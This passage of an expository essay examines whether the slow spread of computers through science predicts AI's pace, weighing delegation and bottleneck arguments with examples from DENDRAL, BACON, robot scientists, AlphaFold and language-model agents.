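# Computers and AI as Instruments of Science: Whether the History of Computing Predicts AI's Pace

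## The comparison between computers and AI in science

Scientists have used electronic computers since the 1940s, at first for arithmetic. A researcher supplied the equations and starting numbers, and the computer worked through them far faster than people with desk calculators could. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on the same kind of machine, but an AI system learns from examples how to produce its answers, whereas an ordinary program follows steps a programmer wrote. Current systems can search a field's literature, propose an explanation for an odd result, design an experiment to test it and write code to analyse the data.

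The computer is the nearest precedent for forecasting how fast AI will change science. Computers eventually reached every branch of research, but this took decades. Economists, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether AI will take as long. Some think the precedent is misleading because a computer only calculates what a scientist asks for, whereas AI can help scientists decide what to ask. Others reply that research also needs experiments, data, checking and institutions, and that these needs will delay AI's effect on science just as they delayed the effect of computers.

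### The stages of research

A piece of research has six stages: choosing a question, proposing a hypothesis (a possible answer), designing a test, carrying it out, interpreting the result and checking it. A baker whose bread has begun to come out flat goes through all six. Of all the things she could investigate about her shop, she chooses the flat loaves. Her hypothesis is that the kitchen has grown too cold for the yeast. To test it, she plans to split one batch of dough, leave half on the counter and half on a warm shelf, and keep everything else the same. Carrying out the test takes an afternoon because the dough needs that long to rise. The warm half rises a little higher, and she has to interpret whether the cold explains all of the problem or only part of it. She then checks the result by repeating the test on other days and asking a baker across town to try it too. If the effect disappears,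 she goes back and proposes another hypothesis.

If she had owned a computer in 1955, it could have averaged the heights of several hundred loaves. With an equation for how heat moves through dough, it could also have calculated the results for forty different kitchen temperatures. It would have helped her interpret results and, where a simulation can replace an experiment, carry out the test. But it would never have suggested that the mill had changed its flour. An AI system that has learned from a large body of writing about baking might well suggest that. It might also propose a test that separates the effect of the flour from that of the temperature, though the dough would still need an afternoon to rise.

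The economists Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, sorted papers from 1950 to 1970 by how researchers used a computer. The most common use was numerical computation (22% of the papers), followed by simulation and dynamic modelling (21%) and statistical analysis (19%). Their clearest example is weather forecasting. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate the coming weather, and Jule Charney and colleagues first made the idea work, on a digital computer, in 1950. Until then, meteorologists had the question and the approach but lacked the computing power. The EDSAC computer at Cambridge ran the calculations that turned X-ray measurements into pictures of molecules for John Kendrew and Max Perutz, whose work on protein structure won the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People still chose the proteins and judged what the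 pictures showed.

Much of the AI used in science stays within the stages of research that computers already served. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) treats AI as one family of analytic methods beside traditional statistics and scientific computing. Where AI replaces scientific computing, it does the same job with fewer resources, and its results are better in only some cases. Other AI systems go beyond these stages. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system. An assistant supports research under close human direction. An agentic system plans and runs computational work over many steps. An "AI Scientist" also forms hypotheses, designs and executes experiments, interprets them and revises its theories. Delegation increases from the assistant to the AI Scientist, meaning that people leave more research decisions to the machine instead of specifying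 them in advance. The disagreement over whether the computer is a precedent for AI is mostly about how much this delegation matters.

### How computers spread through science

The ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1946, ran about 1,000 times faster than the mechanical devices before it. Universities began to install digital computers in 1950. The UNIVAC I, one of the few models on sale, cost $1.5 million in 1951 (about $15 million in 2025 dollars). Until IBM released its 650 in 1954, most universities that wanted a computer built their own. Aldighieri and Malpassi studied 184 American research universities, the last of which got its first computer in 1969. Within a decade of an installation, about a tenth of a university's papers mentioned or used computers. Physicists and engineers adopted computers early, while life and health scientists adopted them later. The number of calculations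 a computer could do per second rose about 100,000-fold from 1945 to 1970, so a lack of computing speed can hardly explain why computers spread slowly.

### Terms from the economics of technology

Economists call the spread of a technology into regular use its diffusion, as distinct from its invention. Diffusion tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the limit. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such a curve, the logistic, to the use of a new kind of seed in different parts of the United States:

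P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of corn acreage under the new seed in year t, K is the ceiling it reaches, b is the speed of the rise, and a sets when the rise begins. A region takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5. A slow pace can therefore mean a late start or a slow climb, and the two may have different causes.

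A general purpose technology has uses in many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in those sectors. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples, and semiconductors and computers as candidates from their own time. They also argued that the makers and users of such a technology each gain from the other's improvements, but that both will innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary sales.

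Economists call a technique that speeds up the making of other inventions an "invention of a method of invention", and the standard example is again corn. Crossing unlike lines of corn gives plants that outyield ordinary varieties by about 15 to 20 percent. Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that breeders had found a procedure for developing better strains, which they had to repeat for each locality. The modern form of the procedure dates back at least to 1918. Farmers in parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, but some parts of Alabama didn't reach that share until after 1948, largely because there were no good hybrids for the South until the mid-1940s. Even a method of invention can therefore spread slowly when it has to be applied separately in each place before people there benefit.

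Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI, may be both a general purpose technology and a method of invention. This combination is unusual. Genetically engineered laboratory mice changed how biologists work but are of no obvious use to an aerospace engineer. Optical lenses come closer to being both, because they were used in spectacles and also opened whole new fields of inquiry through microscopes and telescopes. But Cockburn and colleagues also name digital computing as an earlier technology with both characteristics, so this classification cannot be used to predict whether AI will move faster than computers did.

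The remaining two terms concern what holds a technology back. A complement is an input that another input needs to be useful, as a hypothesis needs a test. The hybrid method needed local breeding, and Cockburn and colleagues point out that learning algorithms need large, detailed data sets, which firms may prefer to keep to themselves. A bottleneck, or weak link, is a stage or input that limits the output of the whole process, however fast the other parts become. If the baker spends one hour thinking and five waiting for dough, instant thinking only cuts her experiment from six hours to five. The economist Charles Jones draws on William Baumol to argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve limits growth. Jones (2025) applies this idea to AI, which he regards as the latest step in more than 200 years of automation.

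A technology can be a method of invention and still face bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) says that AI would give productivity growth a lasting boost if it proved to be such a method. It also reports that as AI eases some stages of research, the bottleneck shifts to physical experiments and validation.

### The delegation argument

With these terms in hand, the case against using computing as a guide goes as follows.

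1. Computers took decades to change science.
2. The main reason was that people still had to decide what to compute: which question, which hypothesis, which test.
3. AI systems can take over those decisions.
4. Therefore the old pace is no guide to the pace of AI.

The best-known proponent of this view is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks readers to think of AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, rather than as a method of data analysis. Similarly, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues in *A golden age of science is coming* that AI can do things that human researchers cannot, even in groups.

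Premise 3 is the weakest part of this argument, because scientists may not let an AI system choose a research question even if it can propose one. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they came to a specific research question, they typically brought the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. This evidence suggests that scientists have delegated part of the choice to AI, which may not be enough to support the premise.

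Premise 2 also has a historical weakness. Even if a human decided on every calculation, that may not be what slowed the spread of computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute the delay at universities to cost and limited access, and say that scientists there saw early on what computers could do. If they are right, one could still argue that AI will spread faster than computers did, but mainly because it is easier to access, not because of delegation.

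### The bottleneck argument

The case for computing as a guide starts from the project as a whole.

1. Research advances only as fast as its slowest necessary stage.
2. Computers changed science slowly because they sped up calculation and left other slow stages as they were.
3. AI, too, leaves many of the slow stages untouched.
4. Therefore the old pace is a fair guide to the pace of AI.

People who make this argument often leave out premise 2, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, premises 1 and 3 would show only that AI will meet bottlenecks, not whether they resemble the ones computers met.

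The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Jones partly shares this view, since he thinks that weak links will delay an acceleration in growth but that growth could well accelerate in the end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he remarks that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. That example would support the delegation argument just as well as it supports his own.

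Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* illustrates what "untouched" covers by listing the offices and procedures that a biomedical project has to get past. Ethics boards approve work on human subjects, and other committees approve work with animals or dangerous pathogens. Universities negotiate over the transfer of data and materials. These steps take many months. Training a scientist to work independently takes years, and revising a paper after peer review can too.

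Premise 3 is again the most vulnerable, because it is easy to confuse two meanings of "untouched". AI may leave each experiment as slow as before and still shorten the whole stage by reducing the number of experiments a scientist needs. If the baker would have spent eight afternoons testing temperature and yeast before she thought of the flour, and an AI system gets her there in two, the slow stage is three quarters shorter even though the dough rises no faster. Whether real laboratories save that much time is an empirical question. The same reasoning applies to approvals, to the extent that fewer studies need fewer approvals.

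### Where the predictions differ

If either argument is right, progress should be rapid in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check a proposed answer quickly. A run of AI proofs would therefore be weak evidence for one argument over the other. Better evidence would come from fields such as biology, where a test takes weeks and a clinical trial takes years.

Suppose two laboratories in such a field have the same instruments and staff, but one lets AI choose what to test while the other uses AI only to analyse results. If the delegation argument is right, the first laboratory should progress much faster, and whole fields should change within years of capable systems arriving. If the bottleneck argument is right, the first laboratory should be only slightly faster. Extra instruments or quicker approvals would then speed up either laboratory more than a better model would, and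 hypotheses would accumulate faster than anyone could test them.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would count against the delegation argument if the hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be right, also stayed flat. The backlog alone would not be decisive, because a laboratory with a thousand ideas and room to test ten can still gain a great deal if the AI system picks the right ten.

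It is also not entirely clear what "the old pace" was. Both arguments are based on computing's slow effect on science as a whole, but Aldighieri and Malpassi found gains in output and citations within a decade of a computer's arrival on campus in the fields that had relied most on hand calculation. Anyone using computing as a guide to AI would then have to specify which fields' history to use.

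## What the scientist specifies and what the machine decides

The idea that computers only calculate is older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never finished. Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on the design that the engine could not originate ideas and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She expected it to help with long calculations that people kept getting wrong. For example, astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the Moon's orbit, but only 101 agreed exactly from one calculation to another.

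The delegation argument assumes that Lovelace's remark holds for the computers that spread through science after 1950 but fails for current AI. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) doubted that it held for computers. He accepted that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could originate anything, but argued that this did not show it couldn't. The engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate ideas, the engine could have done so too.

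Turing also said that machines often surprised him. Knowing the rules a machine follows doesn't mean knowing all their consequences. Three years later, for example, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs, with a small nonlinear term added to the force. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain. Instead it spread out, returned to where it had started and spread out again, and the attempt to explain this helped lead to chaos theory. The physicist Iulia Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, treats the simulation as the start of computational physics. The computer had followed its instructions exactly and still produced something new, but people had chosen the system, noticed that the result was odd and worked out why it mattered.

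In his reply about learning, Turing wrote that if a person trains a machine instead of programming each step, the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a teacher is no longer ordering the machine to do something he knows how to do himself.

### Five levels of delegation

Whether a machine can "originate" something is hard to settle, partly because the word has many meanings. It is easier to identify which research decisions people leave to the machine. The table below orders these decisions from least to most delegation, using the example of the baker with the flat loaves.

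| Level | What the machine decides | The baker's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arithmetic | Nothing beyond the steps of a calculation that someone specified | It averages the heights of the loaves |
| 2. The best hypothesis in a fixed space | Which of the answers that people have defined fits the data best | It finds the likeliest cause among all combinations of temperature, yeast and rising time |
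| 3. The next experiment from a fixed list | Which test to run next, given the results so far | It picks tomorrow's batch from forty settings she has listed |
| 4. A new kind of experiment | A test that nobody listed | It suggests measuring the gas the dough gives off |
| 5. The question and the concepts | What to study, and in what terms | It proposes studying flour instead of loaves, and invents a measure of dough strength |

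The "space" at level 2 is the hypothesis space, the set of possible answers that a person or machine can consider. If nobody includes the flour among the possible causes, a machine at level 2 cannot identify it as the cause, however fast the machine searches.

These levels describe who decides, not how well. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Ross King makes the same point about his own six-step scale of autonomy: a system that works within a question set by people may make an important discovery, while a fully independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work. A machine at the lowest level can still help people work at the highest. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used the EDSAC-2 computer at Cambridge to do arithmetic, and the results led them to a new question, a conjecture about elliptic curves that is now one of the Millennium Prize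 Problems.

### DENDRAL and the complete list of molecules

In the 1960s, computers began to do more than calculate. In 1965 a group at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, a program for finding the structure of molecules. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted a way to identify chemical compounds on Mars, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) described the program's task as finding the most plausible hypothesis of a molecule's structure.

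The data came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. A chemist then has to work out which structure would have broken that way. This is difficult because the same atoms can often be arranged in a great many ways. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) explains how the program handled this in three steps.

1. A planning program examined the spectrum and ruled parts of the molecule in or out.
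2. A generator listed every arrangement of the atoms that was consistent with those constraints and with the rules of chemical bonding, each exactly once.
3. A testing program predicted how each candidate would break up, so that it could reject those whose predicted spectrum didn't match the real one.

In one sample session with the generator, the molecule had twelve carbon atoms, fourteen hydrogens and one oxygen. The chemist typed in what other evidence had shown, for instance that the oxygen was attached to a ring of five carbons and that there were no rings of three or four. The program treated some groups of atoms as single blocks and found 18 ways to join the blocks. When it replaced the blocks with their atoms, the 18 arrangements became 29 and then 47. The chemist could look through all 47 remaining possibilities or add another constraint.

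This is level 2. The program proposed hypotheses more thoroughly than a chemist would, since a person can easily overlook one of many possibilities. But it could only propose arrangements of atoms and bonds, not that the sample was contaminated or that the theory of bonding was wrong.

The program also needed a great deal of help from chemists. When Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry, first saw it run, he realized how little chemistry it contained. He assigned experts from his laboratory to work with Bruce Buchanan almost daily to turn their knowledge into rules. The group worked through amino acids, ketones, ethers, alcohols and several other families of compounds, roughly one after another.

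By the 1970s, a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, had taken over part of this work. From the structures and spectra of known molecules, it inferred rules about how such molecules break apart, which amounted to a small piece of chemical theory. DENDRAL could then use these rules to form hypotheses about the structures of unknown molecules.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley began in 1977, looked for equations. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt it and describe its core rule in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*. If one quantity rises while another falls, the program multiplies them. If they rise or fall together, it divides one by the other. If the result is the same for every observation, the program reports it as a law. Otherwise it treats the result as a new quantity and applies the rule again.

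Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). The program's authors tested it on three invented planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the rule is to divide D by P, which gives D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply it by D, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, and multiplying them gives D³/P². This is 1 for every planet, so the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period, as Kepler found.

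The philosopher Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects that people had done much of the discovering before the program started. Its developers admitted that they had made up planets to fit the law exactly, although a later version worked with more realistic figures. For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, they gave the program most of the answer by telling it to examine the sines of the angles.

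Heeffer then looks at the measurements that scientists before Kepler had. Ptolemy's second-century table gives light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees from the perpendicular and bending to 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. Each step in the second series is half a degree smaller than the one before. The formula r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle going in and r the angle after bending, fits every entry exactly, but it is not the correct law of refraction. Ptolemy, or someone after him, seems to have smoothed the figures according to a custom of ancient astronomers. A program looking for patterns in the table would have found that custom instead of the law.

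An experiment with people supports Heeffer's point about who did the hard part. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that 14 people received data equivalent to Kepler's without being told what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using search methods similar to BACON's. So a fair share of people can find the law once someone has picked out the right two columns of numbers, which Kepler had to do himself.

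Later versions of the program did somewhat more. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a program that could identify and ignore irrelevant variables. *BACON.5* describes one that defined theoretical terms and postulated intrinsic properties, which are numbers that belong to a substance or object, such as its specific heat. That is a modest step towards level 5, because the program added a concept that wasn't in its data. In the same period, Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO generated mathematical concepts and conjectures. But King thinks the general problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify is still unsolved.

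A narrow hypothesis space can also be an advantage when data are scarce and noisy. Miller and Banerjee gave their rebuilt BACON and a modern equation-finding program, PySR, the same 27 data points on electric current. BACON found the correct form of the law even when the data were noisy, whereas PySR found it only when there was no noise. PySR did better on larger and more complicated data sets. A program doesn't have to learn from data what people build into it in advance, so a machine that needs less specification may need more observations.

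### Machines that choose experiments

Hypotheses can also come from the literature. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers connected fish oil with the thickness of blood, and another connected the thickness of blood with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. No paper connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, and Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. His method became a procedure for software, which searches for a term A linked to B in one literature and B linked to C in another, then checks that no paper has linked A to C. The hypothesis space is every pair of terms in the database, so it is far broader than DENDRAL's. But each link is much weaker evidence than a matching spectrum, so someone still has to test the hypothesis.

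Robot scientists closed that gap for a few kinds of experiment. Adam, which King and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, studied gene function in yeast. It stored its background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, and ran them with laboratory robots. It then used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis.

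A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how this works. Two genes are equally likely to be responsible for a step in the yeast's metabolism. The robot can grow a strain that lacks gene A. If A is the right gene, the strain will fail to grow nine times in ten, and if it isn't, one time in ten. Should the strain fail, the probability of A goes up from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

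An experiment that would give the same result whichever gene was right would leave the probability at 0.5, so there is no reason for the program to use robot time on it.

Adam worked at levels 2 and 3. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of this kind, though he is describing his own project. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs. Eve relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on a statistical model that predicted which compounds were worth testing next. People had chosen the targets and the assays (laboratory tests) in advance. King traces the self-driving laboratory back to Eve. In such a laboratory, the software that runs the automated equipment uses the results so far to choose the next experiment, within a set domain.

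### One protein at several levels

Proteins are a good example for comparing levels because scientists study them with simulations, trained models and AI agents. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

The first way to study the shape is to simulate the forces between the atoms. Scientists choose a function U that gives the energy of any arrangement of the atoms, and the computer solves Newton's equation for each one:

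m × d²x/dt² = −∂U/∂x

Here m is the atom's mass and x its position. The computer calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step covers one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so following the protein for a microsecond takes at least half a billion steps. People choose the protein, the energy function, the temperature and the starting positions. The computer is at level 1, doing what Lovelace described.

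AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google DeepMind, finds the shape without simulating the forces. In outline it is a function

shape = f(sequence, θ)

where the sequence is the order of the amino acids and θ stands for a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers trained it on proteins whose shapes experimenters had already measured, adjusting θ until the predicted shapes came close to the measured ones. The trained model then predicts the shape of a protein that nobody has measured. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins.

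AlphaFold needs a collection of known protein shapes, which took experimenters decades to build, instead of the good theory of the forces that a simulation needs. It predicts only the final shape, whereas a successful simulation would also show how the chain folds into it. Like DENDRAL, AlphaFold is at level 2 of delegation, with people setting the problem, the form of the answer and the measure of success.

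An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, databases or instruments. Most current agents are built on a language model, which has been trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing, including computer code. A scientist could ask such an agent for a way to slow down a disease without naming a protein. The agent might search the literature, settle on a protein that seems to drive the disease, look up its shape in AlphaFold's database and write a script that simulates how a drug would fit. It might then choose an assay to test whether the drug actually binds. The agent now decides when to use the simulation and the trained model.

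In this example the agent works at levels 2 to 4 and at the lower edge of level 5, because the person chose the disease and the agent chose the question about it. Real systems cover parts of this range. Coscientist (2023) combined language models with web searches, code and automated equipment to design and run chemistry experiments. Robin and Google's Co-Scientist propose biomedical hypotheses and tests, but people do much of the laboratory work.

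A language model can also write a method instead of giving an answer. The climate scientist DeWitt illustrates this with differential equations in *The new AI for science is different*. A neural network can learn to guess the solution from thousands of solved examples, which someone first has to produce with an ordinary numerical program. A language model can instead devise a procedure for solving the equation, possibly the same one a mathematician would have found. DeWitt compares the network to a forecaster who guesses tomorrow's weather from a feel for old weather maps, and the language model to one who uses intuition to find better equations and then calculates the forecast from them.

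### Whether AI is harder to follow than a simulation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to someone if they don't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. Nobody can read through half a billion steps of a protein simulation, so scientists who rely on the result are trusting a process they haven't followed. Humphreys thought that this changed the nature of the work, and that at such speeds "the quantitatively different becomes the qualitatively different" (quoted in Georgescu).

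Trained networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not, because it is hard to know why their steps are the right ones. A simulation has too many steps to read, but each one applies a rule that somebody wrote down and can defend. If the simulated protein falls apart, a scientist can ask whether the energy function was wrong or the time step too long, change one of them and run it again. In a trained network, a person could in principle check every multiplication, but nobody can easily say why θ has the values it has, or what a particular number in it stands for. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't point to an assumption that someone can correct.

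Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. He could still have explained the program completely, because he had written it. People who train a neural network don't write the procedure it learns, and they can't explain it completely. Turing foresaw roughly this situation for the teachers of learning machines.

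The contrast is less sharp in practice. Scientists often adjust the energy functions in simulations until they match experiments, and some of the resulting numbers have no deep justification either. When AI produces a proof, an equation or a program, people can examine it even if they can't follow how the AI arrived at it. DeWitt points out that scientists have trouble explaining their own intuitions too. Opacity is a much bigger problem when the output is a bare answer, such as a predicted shape or a recommendation to test one compound out of thousands.

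Georgescu argues that the distinctive ability of agents, combining many different kinds of information, creates a further difficulty, because the path from evidence to conclusion becomes harder for a scientist to trace as the number of sources grows. She concludes that science will still need scientists, since discovering something isn't the same as understanding it. Scientists may well remain necessary for understanding, but it doesn't follow that discovery must wait for understanding. Her own example is quantum mechanics, which physicists have used with great success while still disagreeing about what it means.

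When a machine's reasoning is opaque, scientists can judge its hypotheses only by testing them. They have to compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one, and a proposed treatment may need a clinical trial. Delegating more of the thinking to machines can therefore add work to the slow stages of research.

### Whether AI agents can make discoveries by themselves

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents are useful collaborators but can't run research alone, and that larger models and better tools won't change this. Their argument is about the natural sciences, where making a new material can take months and the result still needs interpreting. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds.

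They argue in part that an AI system depends on someone else's choice of question. In the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries, an AI system can look for materials that conduct ions well. But someone must first decide whether conductivity is the property that most needs improving, or whether it is stability or ease of manufacture. They say the same of AlphaFold, which solved a problem that scientists had stated fifty years before and whose solutions they could score unambiguously.

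Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, are far more enthusiastic about AI but reach a similar conclusion. They think AI differs in kind from earlier instruments because it is beginning to propose and criticise models. Some of them built Denario, a group of cooperating agents. People asked it to look for the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent, and it found them. They write that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human", and point to Newton, Maxwell and Einstein as examples.

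Those examples cannot show much about the limits of machines, since Newton had no machines to compete with. Jimenez and colleagues also concede something more important for the pace of science, that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine existing ideas, and that AI is superb at this. If so, people could choose all the deepest questions themselves and still delegate most of the thinking in ordinary research.

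Bisht and colleagues' second objection is that journals publish successes, so a model trained on papers learns little about failed experiments or the practical knack of making an experiment work. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. This is good evidence that the missing information matters, and it suggests that laboratories could fill at least part of the gap by keeping and sharing records of their failures.

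Their own experiment tested how varied AI hypotheses are. They gave 12 leading models from four providers about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, ideas from different providers' models scored 0.64 for the materials papers, against 0.72 for repeated ideas from a single model. By their measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ideas, and asking ten different models raised that to just 3.6. The models can evidently consider almost any subject, but the hypotheses they tend to produce are much less varied. The same figures for ten human scientists would be a useful comparison, since they might also think alike after reading the same paper.

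Evidence also suggests that agents are poor at revising their beliefs. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a belief because it had been refuted in only 26 percent.

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how this can go wrong at level 3, the choice of the next experiment. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to discover an unknown equation by choosing 24 measurement points over 12 rounds. The curve was smooth except for a narrow peak covering 7 percent of the range of one variable, and none of the starting data fell inside the peak. Choosing all 24 points at random would sample the peak at least once with probability 1 − 0.93²⁴, or about 82 percent. Sonnet 5.5 sampled it in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol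 in one.

Two habits, each sensible on its own, explain this. Each round, the models received a ranking of their candidate equations, based on a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms. Until a measurement hit the peak, any equation with a peak scored worse than a smooth curve. The models also tended to measure where their best equations disagreed, GPT-6.1-Sol most consistently. But the smooth curves all agreed across the stretch where the peak was hidden, so there seemed to be nothing to learn from measuring there. Both models also tended to measure at whole numbers, and neither ever hit a peak that lay between two of them.

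The main difficulty was measuring inside the peak, not writing the right equation. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 found the correct equation in all ten cases where it had measured at three or more places inside the peak. The task was artificial, and the models couldn't run code, although research agents normally can. A simple rule that always measured in the middle of the widest gap hit the peak in all 32 trials, although Cang had specified which variable to search. Giving an agent such a rule would not be hard.

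King's position is close to this. His survey's central thesis is that machines can already perform the individual components of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. This works as a reply to Bisht and colleagues, though the survey doesn't answer them directly. King wants to combine language models with formal logic, simulation, laboratory robots and a permanent record of rival hypotheses and their probabilities.

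Bisht and colleagues would point to another result from the Ríos-García evaluation. The ability of the underlying model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the software built around it for only 1.5 percent, so adding more of that software looks unpromising. But the evaluation could cover only existing kinds of software, most of which give a language model some tools and a memory. King has a more demanding kind in mind. Adam revised its probabilities by a fixed rule after every experiment, so it could not ignore a result as those agents did.

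The two sides also recommend much the same thing. Bisht and colleagues call for a lasting record of hypotheses whose probabilities change with each result, and they expect it to need a mixture of neural networks and formal representations. They dispute whether language models, given how they are trained, are good enough components. King accepts that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist, and that systems rarely decide independently which problems are important. Nobody has yet built the integrated system he describes at the breadth of a modern language model, so his thesis remains untested. As of 2026, full autonomy at level 5 is an aim in the natural sciences, though scientists have delegated work to machines at levels 2 and 3 for decades.

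### What is new about current AI

Computers have proposed hypotheses since the 1960s, and by the 2000s one was choosing and carrying out its own experiments. Language-model agents differ from these earlier systems in how many subjects a single system can deal with and how little a person has to specify first. DENDRAL's builders needed experts at hand almost every day to add knowledge about one family of compounds after another, and none of that work would have helped it study yeast. The same language-model agent can accept a request of a sentence or two about either chemistry or genetics.

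This is a difference of degree, but it could have large effects. Cutting the time it takes to specify a hypothesis space from several years of a team's work to a minute would let any scientist try one on any problem, instead of limiting them to a few well-funded problems.

The early systems also complicate the use of computing as a precedent, because scientists delegated real decisions to them and science as a whole was not transformed. Supporters of the delegation argument can say that these systems were too narrow and that broad systems remove this limitation, while supporters of the bottleneck argument can say that a shortage of hypotheses was never the main constraint on laboratories. DENDRAL fits the first explanation fairly well, since its data were already in hand and each new class of compounds took months of expert effort. Swanson's method fits the second better, since it could produce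 links across the whole of medicine with little effort, but every link still needed a test.

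## What slowed computing, and which obstacles AI still meets

A biologist who wanted to use a computer in 1955 had to find a machine, book time on it, learn to program it (or persuade someone who could) and put her measurements on punched cards. If the answer looked odd, she had to decide whether to believe it. She also had to do the lab work, such as growing cells. These obstacles all slowed the spread of computers through science, but some lasted much longer than others, and AI faces only some of them.

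### Price and access

Aldighieri and Malpassi blamed cost and limited access for the delay at universities, and both problems took decades to ease. Scientists without their own computer had to share a central one. They handed in a stack of punched cards and came back hours later, or the next day, for the printout, so one mistyped character could delay their work by a day. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation released the PDP-8, which at about $18,000 was cheap enough for a single laboratory to buy. The IBM Personal Computer followed in 1981 at $1,565.

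For most scientists, price and access are no longer serious obstacles to using AI. It runs on computers and networks that people already own, so a scientist can often try a new model on the day a company releases it. Using one is also cheap. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4o mini, a more powerful model, cost 15 cents. Agents use far more tokens, but many laboratories could afford them too. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Training a leading model costs far more than a university can pay, but few scientists need to do that.

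### The labour of programming

To give ENIAC a new problem, its programmers moved cables and set switches, which could take days. Later machines stored their instructions in memory, but people still had to write them in codes close to the machine's own. John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the programming language FORTRAN, estimated that programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer around 1954. FORTRAN came out in 1957 and let scientists write something close to algebra, though they still had to spell out every step.

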